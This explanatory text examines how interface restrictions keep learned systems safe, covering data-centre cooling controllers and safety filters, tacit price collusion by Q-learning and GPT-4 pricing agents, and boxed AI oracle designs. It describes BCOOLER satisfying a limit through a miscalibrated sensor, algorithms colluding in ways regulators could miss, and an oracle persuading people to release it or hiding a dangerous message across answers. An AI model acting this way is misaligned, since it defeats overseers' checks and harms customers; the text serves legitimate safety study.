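A cooling controller acts directly on pumps, fans and chillers, whereas a false theorem does harm only if somebody acts on it. Engineers have let learned controllers run such machinery since 2018, restricting them in much the way the interface view recommends. Data centres are a natural place to try this because they need so much cooling. It takes 30–40% of the energy in a typical one, according to Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

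### Google's controller of 2018

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings to the people running Google's cooling plants. DeepMind claimed the system cut the cooling bill by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised that figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

The operators found the recommendations too laborious to carry out by hand, so the next version sent its commands straight to the plant. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

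1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards combinations whose effects it is unsure about, along with any that break the operators' list of limits.
4. It sends the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre.
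5. A local control system checks the settings against its own limits before carrying them out.

If the controller breaks a limit anyway, an automatic monitor takes over. The operators can also return to the plant's ordinary rules at any time. The local check matters most to the interface view, because it applies the same test to a proposed setting however capable the software that proposed it.

By the company's own figures, energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when the controller started and about 30% below nine months later. The operators kept the controller within a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and planned to widen the range later.

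### A plant with twelve settings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account of a later controller, BCOOLER, which ran the chilled-water plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) expresses doubt that public sources establish whether Google's own controller used reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). But Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, say that its core algorithm was similar to BCOOLER's.

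At one site, BCOOLER controlled 12 settings. They included a target temperature between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C) for each of three chillers, the number of chillers, cooling towers and pumps to run, and the flow and pressure of the water. BCOOLER received a higher reward when the plant used less energy.

The controller also had to respect two kinds of limit. Software could guarantee the 59 limits on its commands, such as a maximum chiller setting, by never sending a command that broke one. Another 24 limits applied to sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. The researchers thought these were impossible to guarantee, because the readings depend on the weather and earlier commands as well as the latest one.

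Every five minutes, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the limits on commands. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and the 24 readings that had limits over the next 15 minutes. BCOOLER discarded combinations that seemed likely to break a limit, leaving a larger margin where the networks' predictions differed more, and usually chose the one that scored best on energy. For 5% of its choices, it tried a promising but uncertain combination to learn from the result.

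The plant ran on its ordinary rules until an operator switched control to BCOOLER. It returned to those rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted combination, and a person then had to switch control back to BCOOLER.

Each test lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the ordinary rules controlling the cooling on alternate days. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other, although Trane, the company that supplied the rules, had tuned them beforehand. BCOOLER stayed within the sensor limits about as often as the rules did, but neither always did so, partly because people had set some of the limits too tight.

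### Strategies that the operators had not used

Google's controller learned to use winter weather to make the water colder than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. A data-centre operator called this "amazing". BCOOLER often spent more power on the cooling towers than the ordinary rules did, because the colder water saved more power in the chillers. Like AlphaGo's move 37, these were surprising uses of ordinary commands that led to a result the designers had wanted.

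Another of BCOOLER's discoveries matters more for safety. One limit capped the water in the shared supply pipe at 45 °F, as measured by a sensor in that pipe. The chillers' own sensors sometimes read 2 °F higher. BCOOLER learned that it could set a chiller to 47 °F and the pipe sensor would still read 45 °F.

Luo and colleagues present this as a sensible correction for a badly calibrated sensor. It was sensible if the chiller's sensor was wrong, and technicians did recalibrate chiller sensors at one point. But if the pipe sensor had been reading too low, the same strategy would have sent out water at 47 °F while appearing to respect the limit. BCOOLER's limits applied only to sensor readings, so they gave it no basis for treating the two cases differently, and their reliability depended on the sensors' accuracy.

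### What makes a limit hold for every controller

A limit holds at any level of capability only if every permitted sequence of commands actually keeps the cooling system in a safe state. BCOOLER could choose among about 100,000 combinations at each of 288 steps in a day, which gives roughly $10^{1440}$ sequences. Engineers can't test each one, but they can sometimes cover them all by reasoning about a single step.

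Let $x$ be the state of the plant, $u$ a command, and $w$ everything that the controller does not choose, such as the weather and the heat from the computers. The next state is $F(x,u,w)$. Suppose engineers find a set $K$ of states, all within the limits, and a rule that permits only the commands $U(x)$ in state $x$, such that

$$F(x,u,w) \in K \quad \text{for every } x \in K,\; u \in U(x),\; w \in W,$$

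where $W$ contains every disturbance that can occur. If the plant starts in $K$, any permitted command leaves it in $K$, and so does the next one, and so on without end. The argument never mentions how the controller chooses, so a more competent controller cannot escape it.

Control engineers call a set like $K$ *invariant*. It usually has to be smaller than the set of all states within the limits. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system can satisfy every limit now and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. For example, a room just below its maximum temperature may already be warming too fast for the cooling to keep it below that maximum.

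An example with invented numbers shows how engineers might allow for this in a server room:

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Temperature ceiling | 27.0 °C |
| Time between commands | 5 minutes |
| Largest predicted warming that a permitted command may cause per step | 0.6 °C |
| Largest amount by which true warming can exceed the prediction per step | 0.2 °C |
| Delay before the fallback starts to cool the room | 10 minutes (2 steps) |

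In the worst case the room warms by 0.8 °C per step. The controller's last setting stays in force for one step before the monitor notices the rise, and then for two more until the fallback acts. The learned controller may therefore send commands only while the room is at or below

$$27.0 - 3 \times (0.6 + 0.2) = 24.6\ \text{°C}.$$

If the controller sends the most harmful permitted command at exactly 24.6 °C, the room reaches 25.4 °C after five minutes and 27.0 °C by the time the fallback starts to cool it. Without the margin for model error, the engineers would have set the threshold at 25.2 °C, and the room could have reached 27.6 °C.

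A better controller could save more energy by keeping the room close to 24.6 °C, but it could not raise the room above 27 °C as long as the numbers in the table are correct.

### Harmless commands in harmful combinations

Limits on single commands do not give this protection by themselves. A controller allowed to raise a temperature setting by at most 0.5 °C every five minutes can still raise it by 6 °C in an hour.

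Settings that are safe separately can also be harmful together. BCOOLER's plant could cool water with the chillers' compressors or, in cold weather, without them. The limits allowed zero to three chillers in each mode, which makes sense because the plant uses one mode or the other. But zero in both would presumably leave the building without chilled water, so somebody has to write a limit that covers the two settings together.

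Luo and colleagues found such limits hard to write. A facility manager could easily tell whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but could not list all such situations in advance, as the capability view predicts. BCOOLER's limits were also too strict in several cases, forbidding sensible actions that the ordinary rules produced.

To protect the chillers, BCOOLER could not switch them on and off more than once every two hours. Deciding whether to turn one off therefore meant predicting whether the others could cope for the next two hours, but BCOOLER's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The researchers used hand-written rules for this decision instead.

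The same restriction would make the threshold useless in the invented server room. If the fallback needed a chiller that could not restart for two hours, the delay would be 24 steps instead of 2, and the threshold would fall to $27 - 25 \times 0.8 = 7$ °C. The engineers would have to forbid the controller from switching off that chiller, or keep a spare running.

### A model that is right on average

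The argument depends on the model's largest prediction error in any state that permitted commands can reach. Engineers usually measure a model by its average error on past data instead.

BCOOLER's early networks predicted energy use with a low average error but were no help in choosing a command. They had learned from records of cooling under the ordinary rules, which rarely varied many of the settings. The networks could predict energy use well from the weather and the building's load alone, so they predicted much the same result for every command.

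The researchers found this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. They then restricted the networks' inputs and trained them on BCOOLER's own, more varied data. This sometimes raised the average error, which they accepted because the networks now predicted the effects of the settings better.

Rare model errors matter more when an optimiser chooses the settings. Suppose that in the invented room the model is wrong about one setting in 1,000, predicting 0.6 °C of warming per step when the truth is 1.5 °C. These errors add less than 0.001 °C to the average error, so a test on random settings would barely detect them. But a controller that compares 100,000 settings will evaluate about 100 of them. They are likely to score well, because the model underestimates how much cooling the room needs. If the controller picks one at 24.6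 °C, the room reaches 29.1 °C before the fallback acts.

A controller that searches more thoroughly is more likely to find such settings, even if it has no information that they are errors. The agent trained inside an imitation of Doom exploited its model in the same way. Its tricks simply failed in the real game, but in a cooling plant such tricks could overheat machines.

BCOOLER's ten networks are a partial defence, because their predictions tend to diverge in unfamiliar situations. But all ten had the same design and were trained on the same data, so they could all make the same wrong prediction, much as two of Lean's kernels shared a fault. The spread of their predictions is useful evidence of uncertainty, but the error can be larger than the spread.

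### Filters that check the predicted state

A safety filter is a program between the controller and the machinery that looks ahead before it lets a command through. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, propose one that works as follows:

1. The controller proposes a command.
2. The filter searches for a backup plan that starts with this command, stays within all the limits and ends in a small set of states that a simple controller is known to keep safe.
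3. If it finds a plan, it passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the most similar command that does have a backup plan.
4. If no command has one, it follows the last plan it found.

A filter that looks ahead handles combinations and timing much better than limits on single commands do. One that looked two hours ahead would let a chiller stop only if it had a plan to keep the building cool without that chiller. The filter also works with any controller, and Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest that it could equally well correct a student driver.

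The filter's own predictions still come from a model. The simplest version assumes that this model is exactly right wherever the filter allows the system to go. The fuller version allows for uncertainty by keeping predicted states further from the limits, so that the true state stays safe with a chosen probability. That probability is only as accurate as the filter's estimate of the uncertainty in its predictions. A later paper by the same researchers, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), warns that even minor deviations from the assumptions can make such a filter fail. It adds a recovery procedure that steers the system back to states where the filter works.

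If the filter itself is a neural network, its safety predictions may also be wrong. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that this can happen in familiar states as well as unfamiliar ones, and proposes accounting for the filter's prediction errors when deciding whether to override the controller.

Engineers can instead assume the worst disturbance and the worst model error, which gives the kind of guarantee the interface view requires. But they still have to know how large both can be, and Thompson's and Layzell's circuits depended on physical effects that nobody had listed. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) also observes that worst-case assumptions lead to overly cautious control and worse performance, so a plant's owner has a reason to relax them.

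### What recent controllers enforce

Many learned controllers discourage violations of their limits without preventing them. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes limits that a system meets on average from limits that it meets at every step. A system that meets a limit on average can still exceed it badly on rare occasions. Industrial plants typically need limits to be met at every step, during and after training, but most standard methods ensure only that they are met on average.

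Correcting a controller's unsafe commands before they reach the machines seems to work better than penalties alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a cooling controller that first imitated an existing one and then had its unsafe commands corrected. It caused far fewer temperature violations than a controller that was only penalised for them. The survey also notes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments.

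*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes a system that replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one and tests each controller in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the data centre. These tests catch many mistakes, but like any model, the twin can be wrong in rare states. *LC-Opt* (2025) recommends a later stage in which the new controller receives live readings from a real data centre and its commands are logged but not carried out. Because the old controller still runs the plant, this stage is safe but cannot show what the new commands would have done.

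The best recent field evidence comes from Zhan and colleagues, whose controller adjusted the fans and water valves of the cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The operator let it control four units in each room, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. The cooling units used 14–21% less energy, relative to the servers' energy use, than under conventional control. The temperature limit was a penalty in the reward, so training did not guarantee that the controller would stay within it.

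In more than 2,000 hours the controller never broke the limit of 25 °C in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers. On a small test system with a stricter limit of 22 °C, the researchers' method again stayed within the limit, but two other learning methods saved energy by letting the air get too warm.

The clean record is good evidence that this controller behaves well in ordinary conditions, but weaker evidence about rare failures. If violations occurred at random about once a month (every 670 hours), there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours. The record is even weaker evidence about a stronger optimiser in the same rooms, which might choose settings that this controller never tried.

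## Pricing algorithms that reached high prices without an agreement

A pricing algorithm may face a rival's algorithm that is learning at the same time, whereas the weather and machinery that a cooling controller deals with do not learn from its commands. In simulations, pairs of simple learning algorithms have ended up charging far more than the competitive price, although each could only pick a price from a short list.

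### Two algorithms with fifteen prices each

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers whose algorithms set prices for similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither seller could earn more in a given period by changing only its own price. A single owner of both firms would charge the monopoly price, about 1.92. The algorithms could choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price.

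In each period, both algorithms set their prices simultaneously, and each then received its own profit and both prices. They kept only the last period's prices in memory and could not exchange messages. Nobody gave them information about the customers or instructions to cooperate.

The algorithms used Q-learning, a basic kind of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table that estimates, for each situation $s$ and command $a$, how much profit will follow from then on. If it charges $a$, earns $\pi$ and ends up in situation $s'$, it changes one entry in the table:

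$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ (0.15 in the main experiment) sets the weight given to new information, and $\delta$ (0.95) is the value of next period's profit relative to this period's. The algorithms began by choosing prices at random to gather experience. They did this less and less often, until they almost always chose the price with the highest estimate.

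A session ended when neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. This typically took between 400,000 and several million periods. Calvano and colleagues then calculated the profit gain

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi_N$ the competitive profit and $\pi_M$ the monopoly profit. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across the learning settings they tried, and 85% in the main experiment. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

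### How many strategies fifteen prices allow

The last period's prices could be any of $15 \times 15 = 225$ pairs. A fixed strategy names one of the 15 prices for each pair, so each algorithm has

$$15^{225} \approx 4 \times 10^{264}$$

fixed strategies. Without memory, it would have 15, because it could only charge the same price every time.

The commands are the same in both cases, but the information that reaches the algorithm differs. Memory and the view of the rival's price are therefore parts of the interface, and a designer who checks only the list of prices would miss them. For example, an algorithm needs both to charge 1.78 while its rival does and drop to 1.54 when the rival charges less.

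Giving the algorithms more prices to choose from does not make high prices easier to find. In Calvano and colleagues' simulation, the profit gain fell from 85% to 70% when the algorithms had 100 prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports a larger drop when prices were added without longer training. The algorithms settled 64% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price with 15 prices, but only 24% with 100.

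### What happened after a price cut

A seller that undercuts its rival wins customers immediately. To find out why the trained algorithms didn't do this, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies.

The other algorithm cut its own price in the next period. If both had been charging 1.78, its price dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the discounted profits of the algorithm that made it by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

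Calvano and colleagues interpret this as punishment followed by forgiveness. In economics, collusion requires both high prices and a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each firm a reason to keep its price up.

### Why designers and regulators could miss it

Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements. Regulators have been fairly lenient towards collusion without one, partly because people find it very hard to coordinate prices without talking. An investigator would look for messages between the firms or an instruction to cooperate, and the simulated algorithms had neither. The only signal was the price, which each firm has to show its customers anyway. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) warns that algorithms may learn collusive pricing rules without human "oversight, or even knowledge".

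A firm that tested its own algorithm might miss the problem too, because the outcome depends on both algorithms. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. As the new pairs learned, it recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. A short test against an unfamiliar rival would therefore have made the algorithm's pricing look competitive.

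### Whether the algorithms had learned to punish

Critics accept that the prices were high but dispute the explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market and also saw prices drop and then return after a price cut. They then stopped the learning and tested the finished strategies in other ways.

When one algorithm was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other usually cut its price, just as it did after an undercut. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible situations eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. Because prices returned after any disturbance, their return does not show that the algorithms were enforcing a high price.

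They also calculated the most profitable response to each algorithm's fixed strategy. The single-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But a plan that anticipated the rival's reactions and could keep deviating raised profits by 17.5% on average. On this account, prices stayed high because the algorithms stopped experimenting before they found that plan.

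Three findings support Calvano and colleagues' view that the threat of punishment kept prices high. After a small forced price cut, both algorithms cut their prices further, which would be odd if the market were simply drifting back to its resting point. Algorithms with no memory, which cannot punish, ended up close to the competitive price. So did algorithms that put little value on future profits, for which the threat of punishment should not matter. In a later paper, the team called the collusion genuine on these grounds and distinguished it from the "spurious" high prices that arise when algorithms start with overly optimistic estimates.

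But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that other researchers have obtained high prices from algorithms that cannot punish. They also measured optimality differently from Calvano and colleagues, who found both algorithms playing a best response in about half of their sessions, with very small losses in the rest. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this check covered only single price changes from the usual path. They stopped most of their own training runs after two million periods, without checking that the strategies had settled. When they trained five pairs to the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4% on average.

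The critics' evidence is stronger on the narrow point, because calculating the best plan covers every possible deviation, while a forced price cut tests only one. The dispute doesn't change the price customers pay, but it does affect what to expect from more capable algorithms. If prices are high because each algorithm has failed to find a profitable plan, a better algorithm might find that plan and bring prices down.

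### Petrol stations in Germany

The simulations do not show whether this happens in real markets. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) objects that the simulations let algorithms experiment freely, which could bankrupt a real firm. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examines German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. The researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices and counted a station as an adopter if several such changes happened at about the same time. Because a station might also adopt the software in response to local conditions that affect its profits, they used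 adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to estimate the software's effect.

Assad and colleagues reported in a 2021 version of their paper that margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with a local competitor. Their 2020 working paper looked at markets with exactly two stations. Margins did not change if only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The price at the pump rose by a much smaller percentage, because the margin is only part of that price.

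The pattern fits weaker competition better than improved demand prediction, which should have helped stations without competitors too. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, conclude that adoption "may have softened competition". But the researchers inferred adoption from prices, and the study does not show how the software chose those prices. For example, rival stations might have used the same software supplier.

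### Whether more capable agents do this more readily

More advanced agents can reach high prices much faster. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market. Each agent received up to 100 periods of data on prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written in the previous period. The instructions told it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents could affect each other only through prices, and they reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 periods.

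Part of this speed comes from what GPT-4 had already learned in its general training. But in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), a more advanced class of algorithms without such knowledge also learned collusive strategies much faster than Q-learning in the same simulated market, although only in some of the runs.

It is less clear that more capable agents reach high prices more often. Some competence seems necessary. Before their main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested five language models, each as the only seller in a market, and only GPT-4 found the most profitable price. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine newer models in competition. The proprietary models kept prices above the competitive level, while the small open models mostly priced below it. Those low prices benefited customers, but they also show that the small models were bad at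 earning profits.

Among the stronger models, profits and prices do not rise steadily with capability. With instructions that stressed profit, GPT-4 earned close to the monopoly profit. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the much more capable GPT-5.2, which captured about 43% of the possible gain on average. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices rose 57% above the competitive level with GPT-5-mini and 22% with DeepSeek-R1. Different companies built those two models, so the gap may reflect training as much as capability.

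The wording of the instructions also affects prices. When Fish and colleagues added that a lower price usually sells more, GPT-4's prices fell to about 1.69, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The agents already had this information, since they answered correctly when asked about it, so the wording made them more likely to undercut without giving them a new ability. When the researchers inserted sentences about avoiding a price war into the agents' notes, prices rose slightly.

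Language models can also reach high prices under more conditions without retraining. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 agents chose how much to produce, and prices averaged 12–32% above the competitive level. The agents in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) sold several products and divided the market between themselves, again without being told to.

*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes contrary evidence from tests of deep Q-learning, which replaces the table used in ordinary Q-learning with a neural network. Deep Q-learning learned to collude faster than ordinary Q-learning but earned lower profits in the end. Against an ordinary Q-learner, it exploited the weaker algorithm instead of colluding.

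A gap in ability does not always have this effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a language model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) set a high price, and a competing model with 14 billion followed.

Greater competence could therefore push prices either way. If both sellers value future profits enough, high and low prices can each be stable, and skill alone does not determine which they settle on. Any algorithm could have picked the high price of 1.92 every time, but capability matters for finding prices that both sellers will keep.

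### Removing memory, slowing changes and hiding rivals' prices

A regulator could respond by restricting the interface. Three possible remedies work in quite different ways:

| Remedy | What it makes unreachable | What remains reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all memory and stop learning | Any response to a rival's past price | A constant high price |
| Limit how often prices change | Retaliation before the next permitted change | High prices and slower retaliation |
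| Withhold rivals' prices | Direct responses to those prices | High prices and responses to changes in sales |

**Removing memory** worked well in Calvano and colleagues' simulation, but algorithms that keep learning still carry information forward in their estimates of profit. Removing memory may also make language models worse at setting prices. When Fish and colleagues erased GPT-4's notes after each period, it found the best price for a single seller in 6 of 12 runs, compared with 12 of 12 when it kept them. GPT-4 still had the record of past prices without its notes, and Fish and colleagues did not report the same test with two sellers.

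**A limit on price changes** would stop Q-learners from learning by live trial and error, since a million periods take 114 years even at one change per hour. It would hinder an agent that needs 300 periods much less, since those would take less than a year at one change per day. Firms can also train algorithms in a simulation first, although a new rival may disrupt what the algorithms learned there.

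In theory, limiting how often sellers can change prices makes undercutting more attractive, because a seller keeps its extra customers for longer before the rival can respond. In the simulation, this corresponds to a lower $\delta$, and the profit gain fell to 16% when $\delta$ was 0.35. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.95 to about that level would require periods about 20 times as long, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. For a firm that discounts profits by about 5% a year, that means one price change every 20 years. A limit of one change per day would leave $\delta$ above 0.999. Calvano and colleagues also note that firms may find it easier to coordinate when they have to commit to a price for a while.

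**Withholding rivals' prices** from a pricing algorithm does not fully hide them, because its own sales depend on them. In the simulated market, a seller charging 1.78 serves about 41% of potential customers if its rival charges the same, but only 25% if the rival drops to 1.54. An agent that knew the demand formula could calculate the rival's price exactly from its own sales. A less capable one would find this harder, especially if demand varied at random. The remedy can also make collusion more persistent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite an experiment in which collusion was more likely to survive a change of partner when each algorithm remembered only its own last price.

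A price ceiling would prevent any algorithm, however capable, from charging high prices. In the simulation, a regulator could delete every price above the competitive one from the list. In a real market, the competitive price changes with costs and demand, and the regulator usually doesn't know it. If the ceiling is too high, the algorithms can still charge too much, and if it is below a firm's costs, the firm may stop selling.

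## Question-answering systems that can only output text

A pricing algorithm picks a number, and customers respond to it in fairly predictable ways. A system that answers questions in words also affects the world through people, but its words might lead them to do almost anything. Some researchers have nevertheless proposed confining very capable AI systems to answering questions. Such a system, which they call an *oracle*, can't operate machines or contact anyone except the people who question it. The provability oracle is an extreme case, because people see only a checker's verdict. Most questions have no such checker, so other designs let people read an answer the system chose.

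Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets the highest possible reward if it escapes, and at least one message it could write would lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an oracle that is free to write anything will send that message, even if it has no other way to escape. To prevent this, the paper proposes one design that removes the message from the possible outputs and another that removes the reward for sending it.

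### A fixed list of answers

The *low-bandwidth oracle* can only pick an answer from a list that people approved beforehand. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". A longer list might contain every message below the length at which people think a message could be dangerous. In one example, the list names the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle predicts which share will do best over the next week. Its reward ranges from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for the worst.

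People read an oracle's answer before the outcome is known, so the answer may change the outcome. If investors buy whichever share the oracle predicts will do best that week, its answer determines the winner. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether the oracle answers. For things that are hard to score, such as which of several research projects is most promising, they suggest that a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

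Even if every answer on a list is safe on its own, a series of them may not be. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If they can't score the first half until they have the second, both oracles may gain by supplying halves that are harmless separately but form a dangerous message together. A single oracle could do the same over two questions if its reward depended on what happened after the second.

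Armstrong and O'Rourke propose scoring each answer before asking the next question, and rewarding the oracle for that answer only. This changes the oracle's incentives, but the oracle could still produce the dangerous message over many questions. Only the limit on a single answer therefore holds regardless of the oracle's aims.

### Answers rewarded only when nobody reads them

The *counterfactual oracle* can write as much as it likes. It works like this:

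1. People ask about a quantity $F$ that they can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle writes its answer, $o$.
3. Usually the oracle then shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer.
4. Occasionally, at random, the software hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. An automatic system waits for the true value of $F$ and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

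The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a scoring rule, such as $-(F-o)^2$, whose average is highest when $o$ is the expected value of $F$. The oracle's answer affects its reward only in erasures, when nobody reads what it wrote, so it gains nothing by influencing its readers. It does best by giving its honest expectation of $F$ in a world where no one sees the answer.

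Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies, rewarding it for accuracy only when its prediction was erased before anyone read it. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased but not when people read them, as the design implies. An oracle rewarded for accuracy when people do read the answer could predict 10.5 for the same company, and the prediction would be correct because reading it would raise the profit to $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$.

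Predicting what would happen without the prediction can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. The design is awkward for other questions. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment works only if someone tests the treatment during erasures. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world shaped by the second one's answer. The oracle must also be unable to influence the automatic scorer.

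The system can still send the release message, and the design only removes its reason to do so. Like Drexler's argument about the translator, this is a claim about propensity, and it fails if training produces a system that pursues something other than this reward. It also doesn't cover harm from correct answers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that advice for someone who appears to be defending themselves may also help that person attack.

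### An agent whose reward ends before the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a physical box with a limit on what the agent is trying to achieve. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. The operator can leave early by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the reward for every remaining step is zero. BoMAI chooses its text to maximise its reward in the current episode only.

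The sealed room stops BoMAI's text from reaching anyone but the operator during the episode. The operator can still act on it after leaving, so the room alone would only delay BoMAI's influence. The delay matters because the episode's rewards are final before the operator can act outside, so BoMAI can't raise them by gaining money or power in the outside world, however intelligent it is.

But BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and it might learn something false. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, its experience fits equally well with the belief that its reward is the number the operator types and the belief that its reward is the number the computer ends up storing. Under the second belief, BoMAI might expect more reward from tricking the operator into starting something outside that later changes the stored number.

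Cohen and colleagues discourage this belief through BoMAI's starting assumptions. Each candidate model of the world gets an initial weight that includes the factor $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the memory the model may use during an episode and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A model that tracks events outside the room during the episode should need more memory than one that tracks only the room, so a small $\beta$ gives the first model a much lower initial weight.

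They prove two main results:

- BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the text in some episodes so that BoMAI can learn. This assumes that the true environment and the mentor's way of choosing are among the possibilities BoMAI considers.
- As $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will, from some episode onwards, never again plan with a model in which its text can affect the current rewards by way of the outside world. This assumes that any such model needs more memory than the true one if it is accurate enough.

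The second result does not specify how many episodes must pass first, and BoMAI might plan with a bad model until then. The assumption about memory is plausible but unproved. As evidence for it, Cohen and colleagues found that the better-performing learning agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer. Nobody can run BoMAI itself, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives.

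The proof shows that a very intelligent agent need not have a reason to seek power in the outside world. However, the proof covers only this algorithm. If someone put a different agent in the room, the room's seal would be the only safeguard left.

Inside the room, BoMAI gains from any answer that convinces the operator, correct or not. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people can discover a faulty answer later and ask for the best criticisms of the next one. That is reasonable for answers that people can test easily. But a convincing wrong answer about the design of a bridge could kill people, even though BoMAI was not trying to affect the bridge.

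### How much a channel can carry

Information theory offers a way to measure how much influence a channel allows. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain a quantity of that name, which captures how much an agent could affect its surroundings in ways that it can also sense. Apart from the choice of symbols, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) gives this formula:

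$$\mathcal{E}(s_0) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n ;\, S_n \mid S_0 = s_0)$$

The agent starts in state $s_0$ and takes the actions $A_1,\dots,A_n$, and $S_n$ is what the agent can sense of the state afterwards. $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits one would learn about the actions by seeing $S_n$. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions. Empowerment is therefore the capacity of the channel from actions to later states.

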